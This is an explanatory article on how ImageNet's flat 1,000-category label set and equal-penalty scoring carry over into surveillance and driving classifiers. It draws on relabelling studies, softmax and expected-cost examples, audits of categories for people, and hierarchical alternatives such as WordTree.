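# ImageNet-trained object classifiers in surveillance and autonomous driving: does a flat list of labels fit the real world?

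## How a classifier trained on ImageNet becomes part of a camera or a car

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image, or part of one, to a category from a fixed list. Engineers write this list, called the label set, before training, and the model can only output labels from it. The best-known label set is the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition started in 2010 in which research teams trained models to name objects in photographs. Methods and trained models from the competition spread through most of computer vision, including security cameras that scan for weapons and the software self-driving cars use to recognise other road users. In these systems, a label can set off an alarm, bring police to a building or make a car brake.

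ImageNet's labels form a flat list of mutually exclusive categories, and the scoring treats every confusion between two categories as equally wrong. But a child on a scooter is a child, a pedestrian and a road user at once, and mistaking that child for a traffic cone is worse than mistaking a truck for a bus. It is hard to establish whether this mismatch causes failures in practice, because few deployed systems use ImageNet's own 1,000 names and most manufacturers do not publish their models. When a system fails, the cause may be the label set, the training images or the rules that engineers attached to each label.

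### ImageNet and the 1,000-category challenge

ImageNet's categories were originally arranged in a tree. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, took them from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into "synsets", one for each concept, and links the synsets by "is a" relations. A husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, a dog is a canine, and so on up to mammal. WordNet had about 80,000 noun synsets, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 images for most of them. Their first version covered 5,247 synsets with 3.2 million images. They already used the tree to improve a classifier, by counting a high score for any breed towards "dog".

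The team collected pictures by entering each synset's synonyms into several image search engines, in English and four other languages. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked whether each picture contained the object. Several workers voted on every picture, with more votes for a hard category such as Burmese cat than for cat. An independent check found 99.7% of the sampled labels correct. However, the workers only judged whether a proposed label fit and never chose among alternative labels. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues later linked this design to systematic labelling errors in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020).

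The challenge kept the photographs and dropped the tree. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers picked 1,000 synsets such that none was an ancestor of another. "Husky" and "dog" could not both be on the list, and from 2012 it held 120 breeds of dog and no plain dog. Each image had one label. The reason was cost: nobody could afford to check more than a million images for every one of 1,000 categories. A photograph of a strawberry beside an apple might therefore count as "strawberry" and nothing else. To be fair to the models, the organisers allowed five guesses per image and accepted any match:

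$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d(c_{ij},C_i)$$

Here $C_i$ is the correct label of image $i$, the $c_{ij}$ are the five guesses, and $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 for anything else.

$d$ treats all mistakes alike. At first the organisers also computed a "hierarchical error", which grew with the height of the lowest category that contained both the guess and the truth, so that confusing two breeds of dog counted as a smaller error than confusing a dog with a container ship. They stopped using it in 2012 because it ranked the entrants in the same order as the simpler measures did. That was a good reason for a contest, but it is little help in judging which of two models is safer to act on, since models with equal error rates can make very different errors. The challenge's stated purpose was to retrieve and annotate photographs, and a wrong tag on a holiday picture does little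 harm, whichever tag it is.

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network that got 16.4% of the test images wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within two years, almost every entrant used networks of that kind.

### What later systems took over

Other systems adopted three things from the ImageNet challenge: the trained weights, the format of one label from a fixed list, and the practice of counting all mistakes equally. A system can adopt one of these without the others.

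A classifier trained on ImageNet becomes part of a camera or a car through pretraining and transfer, which means training a model on one dataset and reusing its weights as the starting point for another task. The network has a backbone, which turns pixels into numerical features, and a head, which turns those features into a score for each label. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows the procedure in a few lines of code. One line loads ResNet-18, a small standard network with 11.7 million weights trained on ImageNet. The next removes the 1,000-category head and keeps the backbone's 512 features, on which the programmer trains a new head for new labels. The new model keeps the backbone's sensitivity to edges, textures and parts of objects but not the 1,000 category names, so a badly chosen ImageNet category can affect a car by this route only indirectly, through the features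 it helped to shape.

ImageNet pretraining is still common, at least in published research. *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design* (Huang, Kane and colleagues, 2026) describes training the backbone on ImageNet alone as the widely adopted approach for detectors, which find objects in an image and give each a box and a label. The RT-DETR family of fast detectors trains the backbone on four million unlabelled images first, then on ImageNet. When the team removed the extra images and the more demanding training, one RT-DETR model fell from 53.4 to 51.6 average precision on COCO, a standard test of everyday photographs. (Average precision, or AP, runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both missed objects and false detections; mAP is its mean over classes.) Their own redesigned detector reached 54.3 with ImageNet pretraining alone. The survey *Rethinking Multi-Label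 Image Classification With Deep Learning* (2026) finds that most models that assign several labels to one image also use ImageNet-pretrained backbones, even though ImageNet gives each image only one label.

The main replacement for ImageNet training is self-supervised training, in which a model learns from huge collections of web images without human labels. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced the current standard model of this kind and reached the best published COCO results at the time by training a small detector on top of an unchanged backbone. Adoption has been slower on smaller devices. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses DINOv3 backbones in the four larger sizes of its detector and an older type of network in the four smallest. In the smallest version with a DINOv3 backbone, average precision on large objects rose from 65.7 to 70.3 compared with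 the detector's previous generation, but on small objects, which on a road are mostly the distant ones, it rose only from 30.4 to 31.4.

Results from driving research also depend on model size. In *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of detector from different starting weights on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. The starting weights came from training on a large labelled version of ImageNet, from DINOv3, and from their own method, which learns from video by grouping pixels that move together.

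| Starting weights | Small model, mAP | Medium model, mAP | Large model, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22K | 38.0 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
| DINOv3 | 36.1 | 42.7 | 48.3 |
| Grouping by motion | 40.5 | 42.2 | 43.3 |

ImageNet weights score higher than DINOv3 weights in the small model but eight points lower in the large one. The DINOv3 backbones have a different architecture from the others, so the training data may not explain the whole gap. Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison for factory inspection in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, holding the architecture fixed. After they retrained the whole network, DINOv3 weights did better on colour images and ImageNet weights did better on X-rays.

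Leading driving research now rarely starts directly from ImageNet weights. NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026) lists the initial weights of ten camera detectors on nuScenes, none of them from ImageNet. Some start from other driving images, some from earlier detectors, and the three best from models that first learned to reconstruct the geometry of a scene. The list gives only the last pretraining step, so several may still have used ImageNet at an earlier one. Other driving teams have also moved away from ImageNet. *DQ3D* (2025) uses backbones pretrained on nuScenes or on large detection datasets, and *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) cites several systems that adopted DINOv3's predecessor to cope better with bad weather.

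ImageNet's format, a flat list of labels, has lasted better than the weights trained on it. To test their model on nuScenes, the NVIDIA team replaced its final classifier with a new one for the dataset's ten classes and retrained. Even without anything from ImageNet, such a system would still classify objects using a short list of labels.

Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) point out in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* that neither ImageNet's top-five accuracy nor the mAP of driving benchmarks reflects how severe a confusion is. If a detector draws a perfect box around a pedestrian and labels it "bicycle", mAP counts one missed pedestrian and one false bicycle. If it labels the same box "traffic cone", the penalty has the same form, though a car might reasonably pass much closer to a cone than to a bicycle.

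mAP may also be only loosely related to driving quality. The large motion-trained backbone of Li and colleagues was five points behind DINOv3 in detection, but in a system that plans a car's path, it scored 88.9 on a planning benchmark against 89.0 for DINOv3. The two tests used different data and software, so this is suggestive at most.

### From a label to an action

In a self-driving car, labeling objects is an early step in a long process. A detector takes camera images or a laser scan, draws a three-dimensional box around each object and attaches a label. A tracker then links each object's boxes from successive moments into a track. The common method, which *Foundation4D* also uses, predicts each tracked object's current position from its past motion, then matches these predictions to the new boxes so that the total discrepancy is as small as possible. The next stage predicts each object's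 path over the next few seconds. Finally, a planner picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted positions, and the car steers or brakes accordingly.

The label can matter at each stage. It can determine whether an object is tracked. nuScenes has ten classes for detection but only seven for tracking, as *Cross-Level Sensor Fusion with Object Lists via Transformer for 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes, because barriers, traffic cones and construction vehicles mostly stand still. The label can also determine what movement the software predicts, since cars tend to stay in their lanes and pedestrians can turn on the spot. If the label changes, the software may lose the object's tracking history, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

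Some newer designs depend less on the label. UniAD, a research system that joins perception, prediction and planning in one network, passes learned numerical summaries between the stages, so the planner can receive more than a name and a bounding box. A wrong label then doesn't necessarily lead to a bad plan, but after a crash, investigators will find it harder to work out whether the label contributed.

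The surveillance chain is shorter. A detector scores each video frame for a handful of categories, such as person, vehicle and handgun. If a score passes a threshold set by the vendor or customer, the system sends an alert, typically a still image with a box and a label. A human reviewer confirms or dismisses it, and a confirmed alert goes to guards or police. There is no planner to weigh one possibility against another, so that is left to the threshold and the reviewer. Much like ImageNet's paid workers, the reviewer sees a picture with a name attached and says whether the name is right. Working out what else the object could be is a different task, and a harder one under time pressure.

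### Softmax and the forced choice

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each label, its score. Softmax is the function that turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The values $p_k$ are all positive and sum to 1 over the label set. Suppose the set contains only car, bicycle and pedestrian, and an object gets scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.95 and 3.32, which add up to 15.66. Dividing each by the total gives 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the model labels the object "car".

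Now add the same number $c$ to every score:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_k$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. For the classes car, bicycle and pedestrian, scores of 12.0, 11.6 and 11.2 give probabilities of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, and so do scores of −8.0, −8.4 and −8.8. If a high score means strong evidence, then an object that strongly resembles all three classes can produce the same output as an object that resembles none of them. The classifier must divide all the probability among those classes, even when the object is a sofa lying on a motorway. Using the raw scores instead does not easily solve the problem, because ordinary training corrects a model only through its softmax probabilities and so never directly sets the overall level of the scores.

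Many detectors have a way to avoid forcing every object into one of their object labels. Some add a "background" category, and others give each label its own yes-or-no score, so an object can score low on all of them. When every score is low, the software usually discards the box. A sofa in the lane is then not mislabeled, but it is missing from the list of objects, and the car needs another sensor or module to detect that the lane is blocked.

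### Why the likeliest label can be the wrong guide

Suppose the object with probabilities 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 stands at the edge of the lane. If it is a parked car, driving on does no harm. If it is a pedestrian, we assume that the person steps out and the car hits them. We assign that collision an illustrative penalty of 100 and braking a penalty of 1, whatever the object is. To make the case for driving on as strong as possible, we assign no penalty to driving on if the object is a bicycle.

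| Action | Cost if car (0.47) | Cost if bicycle (0.32) | Cost if pedestrian (0.21) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 0 | 100 | 21 |
| Brake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected cost is the sum, across the row, of each cost multiplied by its probability. Braking has the lower expected cost by a factor of 21, although the top label is "car" and a pedestrian is the least likely of the three. With these costs, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 100.

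This rule works only if a stated probability of 0.01 means that about one in a hundred such cases is a pedestrian. If the stated probabilities are too high, the car will brake for shadows, which can injure people in the car behind. If they are too low, it will fail to brake for people. But the label set in this example was adequate, since it included "pedestrian" and the classifier gave that label a reasonable probability. The mistake would be made by an engineer who passed on only the most probable label and discarded the other probabilities.

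Standard training does not teach a classifier how serious these mistakes are. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. If the object is a pedestrian, the loss is $-\ln 0.21$, or about 1.56, however the remaining 0.79 is divided between car and bicycle. A label hierarchy, which arranges the labels as a tree, can penalize some confusions more than others. But Mori and colleagues show that distance in a tree falls short because it is the same in both directions, while mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child.

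### Distribution shift and label-set mismatch

A classifier can also fail because the data it receives in use differs from its training data. This is called distribution shift, and its two forms need different remedies.

In the first form, objects keep their labels but look different from those in the training set, as pedestrians do at night, in rain or through a ceiling camera's wide lens. Even by day, objects in ImageNet photographs tend to appear larger than they do to a surveillance camera. In ImageNet's average category the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, while a person at the far end of a car park may fill well under 1%. The remedy is to train on more images from the place of use, or to imitate its conditions in training.

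The other form is a change in how often each category appears. ImageNet is close to balanced, with between 732 and 1,300 training images in every category, unlike any street or school corridor. Such a change can alter the best label for the same image. Suppose the model in the example learned from equal numbers of cars, bicycles and pedestrians, but is used outside a school where pedestrians are four times as common as either of the others. Multiplying the pedestrian's 0.21 by four and rescaling the probabilities to total 1 gives about 0.29 for car, 0.19 for bicycle and 0.52 for pedestrian, so the best label is now "pedestrian". Engineers can make this correction without retraining if they know the new frequencies and the original probabilities were sound.

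Label-set mismatch is a different fault, in which the categories a model can output do not match the distinctions its task requires. The 1,000 ImageNet categories include "scuba diver", "groom" and "ballplayer" but no general category for a person, so a model restricted to them could not report a pedestrian however many street scenes it had trained on. More subtly, a list with "pedestrian" but no "child" is adequate only for a car that treats all pedestrians with the caution due to children.

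One way to tell the two faults apart is to imagine that the model always picked the best available label. If the system would then behave correctly, the fault lay in the images or their frequencies, and better data could fix it. If it would still fail, more data of the same kind will not help, and the engineers must change either the list of labels or what the system does with each label. Real failures often mix the two. A category that is rare on the road is also rare in the training images, and dataset designers are tempted to merge it into a larger one or leave it out. If they do, the shortage of images leads to a missing label.

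## ImageNet's labels, re-examined

A fair first test of the flat label set uses ImageNet's own photographs, because a change of camera, place or task cannot explain a failure on them. This mainly tests the scoring and the format of one label per image. It is also relevant to the trained weights, because a model trained on flawed labels may learn their flaws.

### Relabelling 50,000 photographs

Researchers usually report accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs for each of the 1,000 categories. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole set from scratch and named the result ReImageNet. Seven people did the labelling after training at the Czech Technical University in Prague. They included dog enthusiasts and car buffs but no wildlife experts.

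Nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind, so the team divided them into 97 groups, mostly by their shared parent in WordNet, the hierarchy that the challenge had dropped. Before starting on a group, an annotator looked through its photographs and wrote definitions that fit them. The annotator then drew a box around each object and chose its label, with help from two open-vocabulary models, which match images to categories given as free text. One model proposed up to five boxes per image, and the other suggested 20 labels with example pictures. In a second pass, still under way at publication, annotators were rechecking each image against suggestions from multimodal language models, which take images and answer in free text.

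| What the annotators found | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One category, original label right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several categories, original label among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One category, original label wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several categories, original label not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Nothing from the 1,000 categories | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Together, the last three rows show that about 12% of the labels are wrong. Only 57% of the photographs fit the challenge's assumption that each has one category and a correct label.

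In 2009, ImageNet's creators found 99.7% of labels correct, which seems hard to reconcile with this. But they checked a sample of the larger dataset and asked only whether each proposed label fit. A worker who sees a snake under the heading "Saharan horned viper" will probably approve it. Volkov's team relabelled one such snake as a sidewinder, a nearly identical American species, after tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

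The share of photographs with several categories, 33.3%, is also well above the 15 to 21% estimated by Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. Much of the difference comes from counting rules. In an early relabelling project, *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) sent only 24,889 of the 50,000 photographs to human raters. For the rest, six models had all agreed with the original label, so the team kept that label and added no others. About 29% of the photographs that people examined had more than one valid label, but the share across the whole set was 14.9%. Tsipras and colleagues (2020) told annotators to pick one label per object and found several objects in 21.6% of photographs. ReImageNet allows several labels for one object, so a woollen cardigan counts as both "cardigan" and "wool".

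Volkov's team also began by labelling every visible object, even those only a few dozen pixels wide, which they say explains their higher share. They later restricted the rule to objects that a viewer notices at once, because the labels had come to depend on how hard each annotator looked. The 33.3% is therefore partly a result of the labelling rules, but Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite a similar share, 30.0%, from another team's earlier hand-labelled sample of 1,000 photographs.

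### Kinds of label fault

The most common problem is that an image shows several objects but has only one label. A photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, its space bar, a desk, a mobile phone, a window shade, a T-shirt and a hooded sweatshirt, and ImageNet has a category for each. The label often doesn't name the main object either. When Tsipras and colleagues asked people to choose the main object in 2,156 such photographs, the majority chose something other than ImageNet's label in 650 of them. For example, some soldiers' portraits are labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, although "military uniform" is also a category and the uniform fills more of the picture. Detectors avoid most of this problem by giving each object its own box and label.

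Another fault is that ImageNet has separate labels for near-synonyms. WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". Kisel's team ran OpenCLIP, an open-vocabulary model, on the training photographs labelled "laptop", and it classified 36% as laptops and 45% as notebooks. Near-synonyms distort scores but would do little harm in use. For example, Tsipras and colleagues name "rifle" and "assault rifle" as a similar pair, and a camera that confused the two would still correctly raise an alarm.

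Some ImageNet categories fall within others, although none is another's ancestor in WordNet, whose tree omits many real overlaps. An Indian elephant can also be a "tusker", and a bathtub is a "tub". Some categories name parts of objects in other categories, as "car wheel" does for "sports car". Kisel and colleagues sorted 151 categories with problems like these into 48 groups, including near-synonyms and things that usually appear together. OpenCLIP correctly labelled 73.5% of validation photographs in those categories and 86.6% in the others. Labels for road scenes have the same problem, since a child can also be a pedestrian.

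A different kind of error arises because the search query that found a photograph also supplied its label. "Tiger cat" was meant for striped domestic cats, but the category also contains South American wildcats and many actual tigers. Every validation photograph labelled "canoe" shows a kayak, for which ImageNet has no category. Of the 50 validation photographs labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered American species, one shows that animal and about 40 show pet ferrets. The clearest evidence of the problem is that Kisel's team found 797 validation photographs that are pixel-for-pixel copies of training photographs, and in every case the copies have different labels. Most likely, the same picture turned up in searches for two categories and workers approved it both times. More careful collection would remove most of these errors without changing the list of labels, although kayaks would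 still need their own category.

### Is a toy gun a toy or a gun?

Volkov's annotators kept running into this question, and looking harder at the picture does not settle it. The object is plainly a toy in the shape of a gun, but a single label can record only one of these facts. Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, argue that many of ImageNet's faults arise in this way, from how words relate to images, and that careless annotators are not the main cause. One of their examples is a guitar-shaped birthday cake that ImageNet labels "acoustic guitar".

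ReImageNet keeps an object's category and adds a single yes-or-no attribute, "rendition", for toys, drawings, sculptures and other likenesses. A toy gun gets the gun label plus the rendition mark. A flat list would instead need separate categories for toy guns, drawn cats and so on, up to 1,000 new ones to cover all 1,000 existing categories.

The attribute helps annotators to be consistent, but it does not make a model recognize that something is a toy. On 410 single-category photographs marked as renditions, every model the team tested did worse than on single-category photographs in general. EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, fell from 88.8% to 79.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 77.9% to 75.6%. These scores also count an answer as correct if it names the thing imitated, so a model succeeds here by calling a toy gun a gun, which would be a false alarm on a school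 camera.

The toy gun is a case of label-set mismatch because even a model that always picked the best available label would get it wrong. A weapons detector whose only relevant label is "gun" cannot report whether a gun is real or a toy, however many toy guns its makers add to the training images. They could instead train it to treat toys as background, which in effect adds a second, unnamed category.

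### What corrected labels do to the scores

An earlier stage of the same relabelling project covered 31,250 photographs in 625 categories and left out most wild animals. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models on these photographs, using both the old and new labels. Under the new labels, an answer counted as correct if it matched any valid category. For multimodal language models, the team first matched any free-text answer to the nearest name on the list. The last column of the table covers the 1,894 photographs that show only one category and were originally labelled wrongly.

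| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 88.2% | 88.9% | 27.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | Open-vocabulary | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
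| InternVL3.5 | Multimodal language model | 64.3% | 72.6% | 39.0% |

The corrected labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7. The ranking changed much less. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 kept the first two places, the largest SigLIP 2 moved from fourth to third, and GPT-4o stayed ninth. Someone choosing a model by rank would have made nearly the same choice with either set of labels, but with the original labels they would have overestimated how much better the top models were.

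Part of each gain under the new labels is automatic, because the team counted any answer as correct on the 1,345 photographs (4.3% of the total) that show nothing from the list. ReImageNet's own scores exclude such photographs and cover all 1,000 categories. They follow the same pattern, with corrected labels adding 5.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for EVA-02. Test sets that reuse ImageNet's categories also inherit its label errors, so their scores need the same caution.

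Bad labels explain only some of the models' mistakes. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the remaining errors of the best models of the time. They found that nearly half were valid answers, but 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

### Did the models learn the list's errors?

Where the original label was wrong, the ranking nearly reverses. InternVL3.5 rises from eleventh place to first, and EVA-02 drops from first to twelfth. Models trained on ImageNet's labels may have learned its errors. EVA-02 cannot simply have memorised these wrong labels, because it learned from the training set and these are validation photographs. But the two sets came from much the same searches and the same kind of checking, so a model could have picked up patterns of error in the training set that also occur in the validation set.

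Some of the reversal follows from how the photographs were selected. A model whose predictions tend to match the original labels, for whatever reason, will do badly on photographs chosen because those labels are wrong. A more informative measure is how often a model gives exactly the label that the annotators rejected, which can be estimated from the published scores. EVA-02 matched the original label but none of the corrected ones on 5.76% of all photographs, or about 1,800. The annotators replaced the original label on 2,972 photographs, so EVA-02 repeated the rejected label on about 61% of them. The same calculation gives about 38% for GPT-4o.

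GPT-4o's 38% is high, given the 999 other labels it could have chosen. Many of the rejected labels are mistakes any viewer might make, like the horned viper, and GPT-4o's rate gives a rough idea of how common those are. EVA-02's extra 23 points may reflect its training on ImageNet's labels. They may also partly reflect GPT-4o's lower overall accuracy, since it gave the original label less often even when that label was right (86% of single-category photographs, against 96% for EVA-02).

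A closer comparison uses two versions of the self-supervised model DINOv3. One classifies a photograph by finding the 11 most similar ImageNet training images and using their labels. The other matches photographs to category names as text. On photographs whose original label was wrong, the first scored 27.1% and the second scored 36.0%, despite being much smaller. The first did better where the original labels were right.

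The corrected labels also contain errors. Annotators later rechecked the photographs in the table's last column. GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the corrected label on about half of them, and the annotators judged the corrected label completely wrong in 50.6% of those cases. ReImageNet's later labels raise the scores on photographs of this kind to 35.6% for EVA-02 and 46.1% for GPT-5.4, leaving a gap of about ten points. But annotators saw suggestions from language models while revising the labels, which could bias the labels towards language models' answers.

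The best evidence that flawed labels do damage comes from an older training experiment. Beyer and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on the original training set and on a cleaned version without the roughly 10% of photographs whose labels a stronger model disagreed with. They scored both networks on their own corrected validation labels. Training ten times as long lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 81.6% with the original set, but raised it from 82.8% to 83.3% with the cleaned set. Since the network was the same each time, it seems to have learned more of the labels' errors the longer it trained on the original set.

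The same team also tested a change to the one-label format, replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each category so that the network could treat several labels as true at once. Together with the cleaned photographs and the longer training, this brought accuracy to 84.1%. On the original photographs with the usual amount of training, changing the format alone raised accuracy by half a percentage point.

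Models also learned which of several correct labels ImageNet would use. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk as well. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71% of the time. They had apparently learned what kind of picture a search for "desktop computer" returns.

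The evidence suggests that supervised models learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including some errors, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect probably matters little for a car or camera that reuses only the backbone and not the 1,000 class names, but none of these teams tested this by training a detector on a backbone pretrained with corrected labels. The greater risk is that a manufacturer introduces similar errors when labelling its own data. If its annotators regularly label people on scooters as cyclists, its detector will learn to do the same, and a test set labelled by the same annotators will not reveal the problem.

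### Categories for people

Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 categories describe people: "scuba diver", "groom" and "ballplayer". ReImageNet's annotators kept to the same categories, so its complete labels for a photograph of a woman on a beach are "sunscreen" and "bikini". A classifier that gave exactly these labels would identify only what she was wearing.

The full ImageNet had the opposite problem. It contained 2,832 categories of people, which held about 8% of its 14 million photographs. The scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen criticised these categories in 2019. A few months later, *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami et al., 2019) reported an audit by a group that included several of ImageNet's creators. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of the categories as either offensive in themselves, such as slurs, or potentially offensive when applied to a stranger, such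 as those based on religion or sexual orientation. The team set out to delete all the flagged categories, along with 600,040 photographs.

The team then found that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories were visual, meaning that a person could recognise them from a picture. A photograph cannot show that somebody is a philanthropist, for example, so an annotator who accepts or rejects that label is relying on a stereotype. Yang and colleagues recommended training models on the 158 alone. They also warned that even an inoffensive label may not be one that a model can or should infer from someone's appearance.

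The audit covered the full dataset and did not change the 1,000-category list. That list has very few categories for people, but people appear in many of its photographs, and models learn from them. Yang and colleagues cite research which found that males aged 15 to 29 were the largest group in those photographs, most of the photographs came from Europe and the United States, and models trained on them made errors in line with racial stereotypes. Replacing the head of such a model removes its category names but may leave the associations in its backbone. Backbones trained on the original full ImageNet also learned from its 2,832 categories of people.

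Using an ImageNet classifier on people therefore requires new labels and training on pictures of people, ideally from the place where it will be used. The new labels should also pass the audit's visual test. "Person" and "bicycle" pass, but "intruder" and "shoplifter" generally do not, because a picture of someone in a corridor rarely shows whether that person is allowed to be there. A classifier with an "intruder" label would still produce a probability for every person in view, based on whatever the people labelled "intruder" in its training images happened to have in common.

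## Classifiers that can give a coarser answer

If a photograph clearly shows a dog of uncertain breed, a classifier limited to ImageNet's 1,000 categories must still pick a breed, because "dog" is not on the list. Several research teams have put WordNet's tree back into the classifier so that it can output "dog" instead. Their experiments test the flat format and the scoring that later systems took from ImageNet, but provide little evidence about the trained weights, which those systems also took.

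### A coarser label at the roadside

Suppose a car's classifier gives an object at the kerb a probability of 0.40 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.25 for vehicle, and the software accepts a label only if its probability is at least 0.70. No label qualifies, so with a flat list the software must either use "pedestrian" anyway or reject the object. In a tree where pedestrian and cyclist share the parent "vulnerable road user", the parent's probability is the sum of its children's, 0.75. That passes the threshold, and the car can act on it because it should slow down and leave more room for either.

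Computing the sum requires no retraining, because softmax already treats the labels as mutually exclusive, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive labels can be added. A planner that received all three probabilities could compute the same sum, so the coarser label helps most in a system that passes on only one label.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, give a medical example. A model looks at a brain scan and assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three types of malignant tumour. Any confidence threshold above 0.33 rejects the scan, even though the model gives a 99% probability that the tumour is malignant.

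### WordTree

Redmon and Farhadi (2016) used a label tree in *YOLO9000* so that they could train one detector on both COCO and ImageNet. COCO has bounding boxes but general labels such as "dog", while ImageNet has specific labels such as "Norfolk terrier" but mostly no boxes. A single softmax over the combined list would treat "dog" and "Norfolk terrier" as mutually exclusive.

Redmon and Farhadi therefore merged the lists into a tree called WordTree. WordNet is a graph in which a concept can have several parents. For example, a dog is both a canine and a domestic animal. They first added the concepts with only one path to the root, then gave each remaining concept the path that added the fewest new links. The tree for the 1,000 ImageNet categories has 1,369 labels.

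The model applies a separate softmax to each group of siblings, which gives the probability of each child if its parent is correct. Multiplying down the path gives the probability of a label:

$$P(\text{Norfolk terrier})=P(\text{Norfolk terrier}\mid\text{terrier})\times P(\text{terrier}\mid\text{hunting dog})\times\cdots\times P(\text{animal}\mid\text{physical object})$$

For the object at the kerb, "vulnerable road user" has probability 0.75, and "pedestrian" has probability 0.53 given "vulnerable road user". Multiplying the two gives the original 0.40 for "pedestrian". To choose a label, the software starts at the root and takes the most likely branch at each split, stopping before its confidence drops below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, it stops at "vulnerable road user".

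During training, a photograph labelled "Norfolk terrier" also counts as an example of a dog and a mammal. A photograph labelled only "dog" affects the scores for "dog" and the broader categories that contain it, but not the scores for breeds.

WordTree lowered the same network's accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories only slightly, from 72.9% with a flat list to 71.9%. The full YOLO9000 detector had 9,418 categories and reached 19.7 mAP on ImageNet's 200-category detection test, although its training data had boxes for only 44 of those categories. On the other 156 it reached 16.0 mAP. It learned new animals well, because COCO has boxes for other animals, but did poorly on sunglasses and swimming trunks. Redmon and Farhadi also expected the tree to help with unfamiliar objects, by labeling an unknown breed "dog" with high confidence, but they did not measure this.

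A successor, *hYOLO Model* (2025), adds a hierarchy to YOLOv8, a later detector in the same family. The paper criticises WordTree as fixed and coarse, with categories that may not match a particular application's needs.

### Trading detail for accuracy

A classifier that can choose any label in WordNet's tree of nouns can reach 100% accuracy by labelling everything "entity", the most general noun, but that label is uninformative. In *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), Jia Deng, lead author of the original ImageNet paper, and a new team including Krause set out to find the most informative labels that still meet a chosen accuracy.

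The method starts from an ordinary flat classifier and gives each label in the tree the summed probability of the categories under it. Each label $v$ also gets a reward for detail, $r_v=\log_2 N-\log_2 n_v$, where $N$ is the number of categories at the bottom of the tree and $n_v$ is the number that fall under $v$. This reward is zero at the root and highest for the most specific labels. For each image, the method picks the label with the highest value of $(r_v+\lambda)\,p_v$, where $p_v$ is the label's probability and $\lambda$ sets how much being right matters.

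| Label | Probability | Reward | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.40 | 1.58 | **0.63** | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Vulnerable road user | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.44 | **1.19** | 1.94 |
| Road user | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | **2.00** |

As $\lambda$ rises, the chosen label for the object at the kerb moves from "pedestrian" to "vulnerable road user" to "road user". A search over held-out images finds the value of $\lambda$ that gives the accuracy the user asked for. That accuracy is an average over all images, so a classifier could meet a 90% target even if it did badly on pedestrians, by doing very well on cars.

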